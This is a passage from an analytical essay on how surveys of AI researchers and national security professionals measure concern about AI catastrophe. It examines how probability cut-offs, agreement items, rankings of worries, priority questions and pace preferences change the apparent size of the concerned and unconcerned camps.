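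These forecasts concerned events that people could check. Fischhoff argues in Issues in Science and Technology that nobody can tell whether experts know how much they know unless the experts state their confidence explicitly and someone compares it with experience. Experts can state their confidence about extinction, but nobody can compare it with experience, so the argument for numbers is weaker than it is for elections or the weather.

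Analysts can still compare probability estimates between groups, average them and recalculate the result without the suspicious ones. The institute discovered how unstable the public's estimates were only because it had asked for numbers. If it had asked the same people twice whether extinction from AI was plausible, many might have said "no" both times and appeared consistent.

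## How the choice of cut-off sets the size of the camps

Even if every researcher reported their credence perfectly, an analyst would still have to choose a cut-off before counting how many are concerned. Take an invented group of 100 researchers who have all given a probability for the same AI catastrophe:

| Probability given | Researchers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25 |
| 1% | 10 |
| 5% | 17 |
| 10% | 20 |
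| 25% | 13 |
| 50% | 10 |
| 90% | 5 |

The hypothetical group's median answer is 5% and its mean is 15.7%. The group resembles the machine-learning authors who answered AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Of those respondents, 25% gave an extremely bad long-run outcome a 0% chance, 48% gave it at least 10%, and the median was 5%.

The number of concerned researchers in the invented group depends on where the analyst draws the line:

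| Cut-off | Concerned | Unconcerned |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1% | 75 | 25 |
| At least 5% | 65 | 35 |
| At least 10% | 48 | 52 |
| More than 10% | 28 | 72 |
| At least 50% | 15 | 85 |

Two writers could both count correctly, yet one could report that three quarters of these researchers are concerned about catastrophe and the other that 85% are not.

The camp shrinks in jumps as the cut-off rises. Raising it from 10% to 11% removes 20 people, but raising it from 11% to 25% removes nobody, because nobody's answer falls in between. Real answers produce much the same jumps because of heaping. An analyst can avoid the most arbitrary jumps by putting the cut-off between two popular answers, for example at 7% or 15%. Few people give exactly those numbers, so it hardly matters whether the rule is "at least" or "more than". But this doesn't help the analyst choose between 7% and 15%, which give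 camps of 48 and 28.

### The same researchers and an agreement item

Now suppose the same 100 researchers are asked whether they agree that the catastrophe is plausible, and each agrees if their credence reaches their personal threshold. A share q of them have a threshold of 1%, and the rest have a threshold of 50%. Thresholds are unrelated to credences. If everyone used the 1% threshold, 75 would agree, and if everyone used the 50% threshold, 15 would. With a mixture, the number who agree is

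75q + 15(1 − q).

This equals 36, the NLP Metasurvey's figure, when q is 0.35. So a group whose median probability is 5% could produce 36% agreement if about a third of its members called a 1% risk plausible and the others used the word only for risks of 50% or more. Neither cut-off would produce 36% agreement if the whole group used it.

The 25 researchers at 0% disagree and the 15 at 50% or 90% agree, whichever threshold they have. The other 60, between 1% and 25%, agree only if they have the low threshold, so for most of the group the answer to the agreement item depends on how they use a word. If 21 of the 60 have the low threshold, the total who agree reaches 36.

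The calculation works for any set of thresholds. Let S(t) be the number of researchers whose credence is at least t, and w(t) the share whose personal threshold is t. If thresholds and credences are unrelated, the number who agree is the sum of w(t) × S(t) over all the thresholds in use. An agreement rate is therefore an average of the camp sizes at different cut-offs, weighted by how many respondents use each one. Many averages come out the same:

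| Thresholds in use | Share with the lower one | Number who agree | Of these, gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 90% | 44% | 36 | 24 |
| 1% and 50% | 35% | 36 | 27 |
| 5% and 25% | 22% | 36 | 32 |
| 10% and 25% | 40% | 36 | 36 |

The researchers' probabilities are identical in all four rows, yet those who agree may all have given at least 10%, or a third of them may have given less. In the second row, about 21 researchers who gave at least 10% disagree that the catastrophe is plausible. An analyst would count them as unconcerned using the agreement item but as concerned using a 10% cut-off.

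Two groups can also have the same agreement rate but different probabilities. In a second hypothetical group, 64 researchers say 0% and 36 say 90%. If each researcher agrees when their probability reaches their own threshold, and all the thresholds are between 1% and 90%, exactly 36 agree. This group's median is 0% and its mean is 32.4%. It is far more divided than the first group, but the agreement rates don't show the difference.

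An agreement rate does set some limits on the size of the camps. Suppose everyone's threshold for agreeing is between 1% and 50%. Everyone who agrees then has a credence of at least 1%, so at least 36 of the 100 do. Everyone with a credence of at least 50% agrees, so at most 36 have one that high. The same limits would apply to the NLP Metasurvey if its respondents' thresholds fell in that range and they all answered carefully. Even then, the camp at a 10% cut-off could be smaller or larger than 36%.

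### "At least 10%" and "more than 10%"

In the invented group, changing the cut-off from "at least 10%" to "more than 10%" shrinks the camp from 48 to 28. Grace and colleagues use both cut-offs for the same results, writing *at least* 10% in their abstract and *greater than* 10% in the section on the three direct questions.

"10% or higher" is the right wording for the 51% share on the question about losing control of AI. AI Impacts reports a median answer of 10% on that question. If 51% of respondents had answered more than 10%, the median would have been above 10% too, so the 51% must include people who answered exactly 10%. The 41% and 47% on the other two direct questions presumably include such people as well, since Grace and colleagues plot all the shares in one chart labeled "10% or higher".

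A reader who took "greater than" literally could greatly overestimate the size of the more worried group. On the question about long-run impact, 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, but only about one in ten gave it at least 25%. The share who gave it more than 10% lies between those two figures. If half of those who answered at least 10% but less than 25% answered exactly 10%, the share would be about 24%. Grace and colleagues have published the anonymized answers, so an analyst can calculate the actual share.

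The wording of the cut-off can also decide whether groups seem to disagree. On the direct questions, Grace and colleagues found a median of 10% among respondents who took their first degree in Asia, and 5% among those who took it in North America or Europe. If "concerned" means an answer of at least 10%, at least half of the Asian-educated group counts as concerned, and no more than half of the others do. If it means more than 10%, no more than half of any of these groups does. A journalist could truthfully report a divide between continents using the first cut-off, but might find nothing worth reporting using the second.

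### A steady median and a shrinking camp

Between 2022 and 2023, the share of AI Impacts respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, so a concerned camp defined by that cut-off shrank by about a fifth. The mean estimate fell from 14% to 9%, but the median stayed at 5%.

The median stayed at 5% because in both years more than half of respondents gave at least 5% and fewer than half gave at least 10%. In 2022, the median would have risen to 10% if about two more respondents in every hundred had given at least 10%. In 2023, it would have taken 12 more in every hundred. The camp at or above a 10% cut-off can therefore be almost any size below half while the median remains 5%.

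The fall in the mean suggests that the change went beyond people near the cut-off. If one respondent in ten had moved from 10% to 5% and nobody else had changed, the mean would have dropped by only half a percentage point. It dropped by five, so very high answers must have become rarer or less extreme.

According to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, the most notable change between 2016 and 2022 was the growth of the group who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 50% chance. This group made up 3% of respondents in 2016. The median was 5% then as well, so anyone who followed only the median through the three surveys would have missed both this growth and the later fall in the mean.

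It is less clear that researchers became less worried in 2023. The drop from 48% to 38% is too large to put down to chance, with 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023. But the samples differ, because Grace and colleagues invited authors from two venues in 2022 and from six in 2023. They report that respondents from the old and new venues had similar opinions, but the detailed comparison they published covers when AI will reach various milestones, not how bad the consequences might be.

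The share of respondents who answered the question about long-run impact also rose, from 76% (559 of 738) in 2022 to 97% in 2023. If all 179 people who didn't answer in 2022 had given a probability below 10%, the share at or above 10% that year would have been 36% instead of 48%, and there would have been no fall. That is an extreme assumption, and many of them probably left for other reasons. Still, some of the apparent decline in concern could come from the survey keeping more of its respondents.

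### Optimists in the concerned camp

A journalist might expect the concerned camp to consist of pessimists. But nearly half of the optimists in the 2023 survey gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Since 48% of the 68% who were optimists is about 33%, a third of all respondents were both optimistic and, by this cut-off, concerned. The other shares follow by subtraction, because 58% of all respondents gave at least 5%:

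| | At least 5% for extremely bad outcomes | Less than 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Thought good outcomes more likely than bad | 33% | 35% |
| Did not | 25% | 7% |

More than half of the concerned camp (33 out of 58) expected things to go well on balance. Such a person might assign 20% to an extremely good outcome, 40% to a good one, 20% to a neutral one, 10% to a bad one and 10% to an extremely bad one. They would consider good outcomes three times as likely as bad ones but still see a 10% chance of something like extinction.

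Among respondents who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. With the same 5% cut-off, most of these pessimists would also count as "hopeful".

Raising the cut-off from 5% to 10% would shrink the overlap, but Grace and colleagues don't report by how much. The overlap must be at least 6% of respondents, because the 38% who gave at least 10% and the 68% who are optimistic add up to 106%. It can't be more than 33%, the overlap at the 5% cut-off, because everyone who gave at least 10% also gave at least 5%. At either cut-off, "concerned" and "optimistic" don't describe opposing camps in this survey, so reporting that 68% of researchers are optimistic doesn't rebut the finding that 58% see a real chance of disaster.

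### Whether any cut-off is principled

The most natural cut-off is 50%, above which a researcher thinks a catastrophe is more likely than not. This works for counting researchers who predict a catastrophe, but poorly for counting those who are concerned about one, because people take precautions against much less likely events, such as by insuring their houses against fire.

At the other extreme, an analyst could count everyone who gives the catastrophe any chance at all, since only a person who answers 0% is claiming that there is nothing to worry about. But the size of the camp then depends on the least reliable part of the scale, where 0% and 1% may both stand for tiny fractions of a percent. Katja Grace points out in AI Impacts' FAQ that this hardly affects the median or the mean. It could, however, greatly change the size of a camp with a cut-off of 1%. If the ten researchers at 1% in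 the invented group really meant one in a million, the camp should have 65 members instead of 75.

Grace also argues that such confusion can't explain answers of 5%, because someone who had a minuscule chance in mind and felt they had to type a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. If so, cut-offs of 5% and above are much more reliable than a cut-off of 1%. But this argument assumes that the person has a minuscule number in mind. The American and British graduates whose median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, and then one in 15 million in a different format, may have had only a vague sense that it was very unlikely.

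Grace and colleagues describe a chance of at least 5% as nontrivial, which is reasonable, but the same description would be equally reasonable for 2%. Nothing distinguishes 10% either, except that many people give it as their answer. The best reason for using 5% and 10% is that earlier surveys used them, which allows comparisons over time. Analysts therefore have good reason to keep reporting the same shares, but not to call people above the cut-off concerned and people below it unconcerned.

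Decision theory offers a more principled answer, but for one decision at a time. Suppose a precaution costs C, a catastrophe would do harm worth L, and the precaution removes a fraction r of the risk. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the precaution is worth taking when p × r × L is greater than C, or in other words when

p > C / (r × L).

If a precaution costs a thousandth as much as the catastrophe would and removes a tenth of the risk, it is worth taking when the probability of catastrophe is above 1%. If it instead costs a hundredth as much, the probability has to be above 10%. A requirement to test new systems might be justified at 1%, while a long halt to AI development, which would also delay any benefits, might be justified only at a much higher probability.

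This justifies a cut-off for a given policy, but not for concern in general. The cut-off also depends on the respondents' values. Two researchers who both put the risk at 3% may disagree about whether to support a precaution because only one of them thinks human extinction would be vastly worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. To learn which of them finds a 3% risk unacceptable, an analyst has to ask them directly.

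### Asking people for their own limit

In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 American national security professionals for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, between April and July 2026. Most respondents had worked in government, and 93% had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy. They weren't a sample of AI researchers, so their answers can't show how large the camps are among researchers. But the survey is a useful test of what happens when respondents supply the cut-off.

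The foreword to the study traces the idea to the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to estimate the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere and then decide whether to go ahead.

Respondents chose a range for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. They also chose a range for the highest risk of catastrophe they thought society should accept to lead the world in AI and gain the economic and strategic benefits. On the second question, 35% set the limit below 1% and 26% set it at 5% or higher, including 12% who set it at 20% or higher. Another 24% were too uncertain to name a limit.

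The institute published some of the results in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a press release. Together, the two documents give four possible sizes for the concerned camp:

| Rule for counting someone as concerned | Share |
|---|---|
| Gave the catastrophe at least 10% | 26% |
| Gave the catastrophe at least 5% | 40% |
| Put the risk in a higher range than their own limit | 45% |
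| Put the risk in the same range as their limit, or a higher one | 61% |

The concerned camp is largest when respondents set the cut-off themselves, because so many of them set it low. Someone who thinks the risk is 2% and would accept only a risk below 1% considers the risk too high, but wouldn't count as concerned at a cut-off of 5% or 10%. Conversely, a 10% cut-off wrongly counts someone as concerned if they put the risk at 12% but would accept 20%.

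The comparison between 40% and 61% is less reliable than it looks, because the two figures don't describe the same people. Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave a definite answer to both questions. Of those 56, 25 (45%) put the risk above their limit, nine put it in the same range and 22 put it below. The first two groups together are 34 people, which is 61% of the 56 but 31% of everyone who took the survey. Even in a random sample, a share based on 56 people would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the true figure could be just under half.

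The press release gives the 61% without mentioning that it comes from half of the respondents. The full study explains this, but the heading of one of its charts states that most experts place the risk *above* their acceptable threshold, and the figure for that is 45%. The 61% also includes nine people whose two answers fell in the same range, and nobody knows whether they put the risk above or below their limit. For example, someone who chose 1% to 5% for both answers might have meant a risk of 2% and a limit of 4%.

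Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also describe the question about limits in two different ways. In the text, they say it asks how much risk society should accept, but in a chart caption, they describe the answers as levels of risk at which pursuing AI leadership would be *unacceptable*. A person whose estimate falls in the same range as their limit may be within that limit on the first reading but has crossed it on the second.

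On either reading, the limit depends on more than a person's attitude to catastrophe, because respondents had to weigh the risk against the benefits of AI leadership. Someone who sees little value in their country leading the world in AI would accept little risk for it. They might end up in the concerned camp, while a colleague with the same fears and the same estimate who valued AI leadership more would find that risk tolerable.

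The sample probably leans towards concern. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited respondents through their professional networks and suggestions from other respondents. They sent 350 invitations and offered $150 for a completed survey. They acknowledge that people who see AI as an important policy issue may be overrepresented. The Future of Life Institute sponsored the study and also published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely. The think tank states that its supporters don't determine its conclusions, and nothing in the results suggests that the sponsor influenced people's answers. The recruitment method is a bigger reason not to apply the 61% to national security professionals in general.

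The press release also presents a probability as the size of a camp, stating that 33% of respondents expected AI to be operating beyond human control within ten years. In the full study, 33% is the *median probability* that respondents gave to this event. The middle half of their answers ran from 15% to 75%, so between a quarter and a half of respondents thought the event at least as likely as not. With a cut-off of 10%, the concerned camp on this question was 87% of respondents.

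Asking respondents for a limit lets them choose the cut-off instead of the analyst, but many would rather not choose one. Nearly a quarter of these professionals wouldn't name a limit, and the comparison left out half of the sample because at least one of the two answers was missing or uncertain. Researchers who have never considered how much catastrophic risk is worth taking might find the question even harder. A survey that used it would need to report respondents who don't give a limit as a separate group, since they haven't placed themselves in either camp.

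## Likelihood, worry and priority as different things to measure

Any cut-off an analyst chooses sorts researchers by how likely they think a catastrophe is. But people also call someone "concerned" who worries about an outcome or wants society to deal with it before other problems. Likelihood, worry and priority often go together, but they don't have to.

A researcher who builds software that reads medical scans might give AI a 10% chance of causing human extinction this century but rarely think about it, because it seems remote from her work. She might worry most about hospitals trusting software like hers when it is wrong. If she had a research budget, she might spend it first on preventing AI-assisted fraud, because she knows of methods that would work and can't name a project that would make extinction less likely.

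| Question | Her answer | Camp on extinction |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction? | 10% | Concerned |
| What worries you most about AI? | Hospitals trusting faulty software | Unconcerned |
| Which AI problem should get money first? | Fraud | Unconcerned |
| Should society do more research on AI safety? | Yes | Concerned, if the analyst counts this |

Her answers are consistent. Worry depends on how bad, close and vivid an outcome seems, as well as how likely it is. Priority also depends on whether effort would help. Conversely, a colleague could give extinction a 1% chance and still worry about it most, because nothing else would be as bad.

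### The one thing that most worries researchers

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) asked about worry. They collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI-related papers to a large online archive between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed a random sample of 99,516. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the team published its analysis as a preprint in March 2026. The team reported a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. It analyzed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those it emailed.

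The survey asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 respondents answered in their own words. The team sorted the answers by hand after topic-finding software proved unhelpful. One researcher drew up 65 categories from a tenth of the answers, and the team settled on 51 after discussion. They assigned each answer to up to three categories, so a respondent who wrote about both fake news and extinction could count under both, even though the question asked for one thing.

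| Topic | Share |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

No topic dominated. The shares of the 51 categories add up to about 137%, an average of 2.7% each, so existential risk was slightly more common than the average category.

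The 3.4% also depends on how the team categorized the answers. It separated existential risk from fears about keeping AI aligned with human values or under human control, about superintelligent systems, and about humans losing their agency. The AI Impacts questions treat permanent disempowerment as equivalent to extinction, so there is reason to combine at least some of these categories when comparing the surveys. Existential risk, the three categories below it in the table, and the alignment and control category add up to 12%.

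Some answers fall into more than one of these categories, but probably not many. O'Donovan and colleagues combined four categories about how people use AI, whose shares add up to 26.8%, and found that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one. With a similar overlap, the five categories related to catastrophe would cover about 11% of answers. That would overstate how many people fear catastrophe, since one respondent counted under "advanced AI" wrote only that AGI was "the most interesting one". But an analyst could defend a figure well above 3.4%.

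The question doesn't mention extinction, so it can't have suggested the idea to anyone. Critics of the AI Impacts survey, such as Thomas Dietterich, objected that the survey did suggest it. The UCL answers are good evidence that extinction isn't the first thing most of these researchers think of when asked what worries them about AI.

### The case against asking for probabilities

O'Donovan and colleagues object that forecasts treat researchers as authorities on the future. They also argue that the 2023 AI Impacts questions leave no room for other ways of framing the risk. A researcher who worries mainly that a few companies will control AI can only give a probability of extinction, which won't show that worry whether it is 0% or 20%.

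They also draw on research in the sociology of technology, which predicts that people closest to a technology will be less certain about it than people one step removed. If that holds for AI, a single percentage leaves out the doubt that makes insiders worth asking. They prefer surveys that ask scientists to reflect on their own field, such as one of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. That question measures priority and doesn't require a forecast.

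Their 51 categories show a range of worries that a question about one outcome would miss, but their open question measures uncertainty no better than a probability question does. Someone who wrote "human extinction" might give it a 1% chance or a 60% chance, and might be confident in that number or be guessing. The range of topics shows that researchers differ from one another, but not that individual researchers are unsure.

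### Why a top worry is a poor count of the worried

A question that allows one answer shows only which concern a person ranks first, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% but worries more about misuse counts as unconcerned about extinction. RAI UK explains that the team valued the answers as a guide to researchers' current perceptions of risk, not as predictions. That is a fair use of them, but a person's top concern is only part of how they perceive risk.

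A worry's rank can also change when its intensity doesn't. Suppose 100 researchers all rate their worry about extinction at 7 out of 10. Eighty of them rate some other worry at 8, and the remaining 20 rate nothing else above 6, so 20 name extinction as their top worry. Then a wave of deepfakes raises those 20 researchers' worry about misinformation to 9. Now nobody names extinction, although all 100 still rate their worry about it at 7.

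Misinformation shows how far rank and amount can differ. In the UCL survey, 8.8% named it. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey by Grace and colleagues, 86% of respondents said the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The samples differ and the surveys were eight months apart, but neither difference is likely to explain a tenfold gap. It would be wrong to conclude from the 8.8% that nine in ten AI researchers are unconcerned about misinformation, and equally wrong to conclude from the share who named existential risk that the rest are unconcerned about it.

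Letting respondents choose more than one answer would help, but it would change what the percentages mean. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked national security professionals to rank threats, and 72% put adversarial misuse of AI among the top three. The shares add up to 300% when each person picks three threats, rather than 100% when each picks one, so a threat can reach 72% without being many people's greatest worry.

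### Rating each scenario separately

Grace and colleagues avoided this competition between worries by having respondents rate each of 11 scenarios as deserving no concern, a little, substantial concern or extreme concern. Five scenarios stood out:

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| Spread of false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| Manipulation of public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
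| Dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI making economic inequality worse | 71% |

In the AI Impacts survey, each scenario on the list received one of the top two ratings from more than 30% of respondents, including one in which a powerful AI system with wrongly set goals causes a catastrophe. That is about ten times the share who named existential risk in the UCL survey. But the order of worries was broadly similar in both. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation were the most common answers in the UCL survey, and the four highest-rated AI Impacts scenarios all involve people using AI to deceive, attack or control others. The two surveys therefore give very different impressions of how many researchers are concerned about catastrophe, although it isn't the chief concern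 in either.

Grace and colleagues point out that respondents may have rated a scenario as highly concerning because they thought it likely, disastrous, or both, and that the answers don't show which. An analyst therefore can't turn "extreme concern" into a probability. Deepfakes, for example, probably ranked first because they already exist, not because respondents thought them worse than an engineered virus.

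The question was also about how much concern a scenario *deserves*. A researcher can judge that a danger deserves concern without worrying about it personally, as many people do with house fires.

### What "should" adds to an agreement item

The same issue is more serious in Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Field asked AI experts to rate statements on a five-point scale, and 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (78% in the paper's abstract).

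The word "should" makes this a statement about professional duty. Most people would agree that structural engineers should be concerned about bridges collapsing, even though bridges rarely collapse, partly because engineers are concerned about it. A respondent could think that an AI catastrophe is very unlikely and still agree with the statement. Another could think a catastrophe quite likely and disagree, because they see it as a problem for governments and not for technical researchers. The statement also doesn't define how bad a "catastrophic" outcome must be, while the NLP Metasurvey specified one as bad as nuclear war. One of Field's tables shortens "should be concerned about" to "should consider", which is an even weaker claim.

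Field's other statements produce camps of very different sizes:

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | Duty |
| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | Likelihood |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | Other people's views |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | Timing and worry |
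| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | Likelihood |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | Likelihood |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | Priority |

Since 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to worry about, at least 19% agreed with both statements. They may have had catastrophes from less advanced AI in mind, or they may have accepted a general duty of care in the first answer and said how they actually felt in the second. The 42% is the better guide to how many experts worry about AGI, but someone who expects AGI next year and isn't worried about it would still have to disagree with that statement, because AGI isn't far away in their view.

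Field identified two outlooks from answers that tended to go together. In the first, AI is a controllable tool. People who expected future AIs to have no goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off a misbehaving system. In the second, AI is an uncontrollable agent. People who expected drives for self-preservation to emerge also tended to think that researchers should be concerned.

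These clusters are groups of beliefs rather than groups of people. Field's diagram links two beliefs if their correlation is at least 0.25, and at that strength one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many respondents combined the two outlooks, including at least a fifth who agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that such risks are overstated. On average, academics and people in industry leaned towards agreeing with both statements.

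Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew the fewest concepts from AI safety research, and suggests that communication should begin by explaining these concepts. That may be right, but people who are already concerned have more reason to read the literature, which would produce the same pattern.

Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people with papers at the NeurIPS conference, and only 111 responded. About 9% of the sample were safety researchers whom Field recruited through a fellowship programme. They hardly affect the main result, because even if all of them agreed that researchers should be concerned, about 75% of the other respondents must have agreed too.

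### Important, but not more valuable to work on now

Two other AI Impacts questions came closer to measuring priority. One presented the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an AI system might pursue a goal that doesn't quite match human values, and that a sufficiently capable one would try to preserve itself and acquire resources to achieve its goal. In 2023, 13% of respondents rated this among the most important problems in the field, and another 41% called it very important. But most did not think working on it at the time was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

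These answers are compatible because the value of working on a problem depends on more than its importance. A researcher may think that nobody can make much progress until more advanced systems exist, or that other problems are just as urgent. Difficulty may also have discouraged some people, since 57% rated the problem harder than others in AI, but Grace and colleagues did not ask for reasons. An analyst would report a concerned majority by counting everyone who rated the problem very important, but a minority by counting only those who thought it more valuable to work on than other problems.

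The other question asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research compared with how much it already did. In 2023, 70% of respondents said more or much more. Because the question asked about a change from the current level, answers depended on how much respondents thought society already spent. Someone who thought it spent almost nothing on safety could want ten times as much and still rank it below most other research. The survey also defined safety research broadly, including work on long-term existential risk, making machine-learning systems easier to interpret, checking software with formal methods, and policy research on spreading the benefits of AI. The 70% may therefore include people who care about reliable software but aren't thinking about extinction.

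Researchers' answers over time suggest that support for prioritizing safety research and the perceived likelihood of catastrophe don't rise and fall together. The share who wanted safety research prioritized more rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022 and was almost unchanged at 70% in 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell by ten percentage points. If support for prioritizing safety research came mainly from that group, it should have fallen as well.

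AI Impacts has since released its 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that 72% wanted more priority for safety research, and that over half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Alexander cites both figures to show that AI experts outside the big companies are concerned about existential risk. The second figure supports this much better, because people can want more safety research for reasons other than existential risk. Alexander also expects that the numbers would be higher today, which is a reasonable guess.

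### What a preference about pace shows

Some surveys ask how fast AI should develop, but respondents who want a slower pace are not necessarily concerned about catastrophe. One of the UCL agreement items was "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten respondents disagreed and 29% agreed. In the same survey, 3.4% of answers to the open question mentioned existential risk, and 9% of respondents thought that the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. Most of those who disagreed therefore did not think that the risks outweighed the benefits.

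Disagreeing with "as quickly as possible" is also a modest position. Someone who disagrees might want to ban advanced AI, keep the current pace, or have companies test their products for a few weeks longer. The 2023 AI Impacts survey drew finer distinctions by asking what rate of global progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. More chose a faster rate (about 38%) than a slower one (35%), and 27% chose the current rate, although 70% of the same sample wanted more priority for safety research.

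A person can also take the risk seriously and still want AI soon. In Field's survey, 23% wanted people to build AGI as fast as possible, 28% wanted it soon but not at full speed, and 42% preferred "eventually, but not soon" and 7% never. Since 77% said that researchers should be concerned, at least 28% of respondents must have held that view and also wanted AGI soon or as fast as possible, assuming that the same people answered both questions. Some may have thought that the benefits justify the risk, or that a slower country would lose its lead to a less careful one.

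The UCL survey contains a similar pattern. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5% of researchers who considered AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as a worry, compared with 1% of those who did not consider it inevitable. The first group was also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. So few of them named either worry that those who did may not be the same people who wanted speed. But an analyst who treated enthusiasm for speed as a sign of low concern would wrongly expect this group to name those worries less often.

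A person's preference about pace shows which speed they think is better, all things considered, but not their reasons or how probable they think a catastrophe is.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. The signatories cite "a real risk" that AI capabilities will advance beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. This stated reason links their request to loss of control much more directly than an answer to a survey question about speed would.

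Even so, the statement gives no probability, and "a real risk" is as vague as "plausible". The signatories asked for the means to slow down, so someone could sign while hoping nobody would ever need them. Signing was also voluntary, so the number of signatories doesn't measure what share of their colleagues agreed.

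## Separating the effect of the question from everything else that differs

The NLP Metasurvey's statement and the AI Impacts probability questions both concern how likely a catastrophe is, unlike questions about worry, priority or pace. In the summer of 2022, 36% of the NLP researchers who took a side agreed that a catastrophe was plausible, and 48% of machine-learning authors gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The surveys differed in many other ways, so this 12-point gap may not be due to the type of question alone. The last column of the table shows which way each difference should move the NLP figure relative to the AI Impacts one.

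| | NLP Metasurvey | AI Impacts survey | Effect on the NLP share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | Extremely bad outcome such as extinction; on the direct questions, extinction or permanent disempowerment | Higher |
| Time limit | This century | None, except 100 years on one question in 2023 | Lower |
| Condition | None | Long-run question assumes high-level machine intelligence | Lower |
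| Cause | Decisions made by AI | Advanced AI in general; on one question, loss of control | Unclear |
| Population | Authors of at least two recent ACL papers | Authors at two machine-learning venues in 2022, six AI venues in 2023 | Unclear |
| Date | May–June 2022 | June–August 2022; October 2023 | Negligible for 2022 |
| Answer format | Four options from agree to disagree | Number from 0% to 100% | Unclear |

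It is unclear how the cause named in the question affects the NLP figure. Logically, a narrower cause should lower it, but when Grace and colleagues narrowed the cause to loss of control, their respondents gave higher numbers.

The effect of the answer format is unclear because it depends on respondents' personal thresholds and on the analyst's cut-off. Compared with the 2023 AI Impacts answers, the NLP figure of 36% is 22 points lower at a 5% cut-off, two points lower at 10% and about 26 points higher at 25%. Both the size and the direction of the effect therefore depend on the cut-off.

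### The size of the event and the time allowed

The cleanest evidence on how the size of the event affects answers comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports answers from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts' median was 2% for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Both questions went to the same panel in the same month and used the same answer format, but the experts' median was 31 times lower for the larger event.

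The difference between a nuclear-scale catastrophe and extinction is smaller, but it still affects the estimates. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The experts' median for extinction caused by AI, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, was 3%. Superforecasters' medians were 2.1% for the catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction.

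If the AI Impacts respondents also thought a nuclear-scale catastrophe was four times as likely as the outcomes they were asked about, everyone who gave those outcomes at least 2.5% would give a nuclear-scale catastrophe at least 10%. More than half of the 2022 respondents gave those outcomes at least 5%, so the share giving at least 10% would rise from 48% to more than half if the question were about a nuclear-scale catastrophe. The gap between the surveys would therefore be wider if both had used the milder event. Four is probably too high a multiple, because "extremely bad" covers more than literal extinction, but it is fairly safe to say that the gap would still widen. This means that something other than the choice of event lowered the NLP figure by more than 12 points.

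The time limit could account for some of that. The 100-year limit on one AI Impacts question lowered by six points the share of respondents who gave at least 10%, though given the size of the groups, the true fall could be between about one and 11 points.

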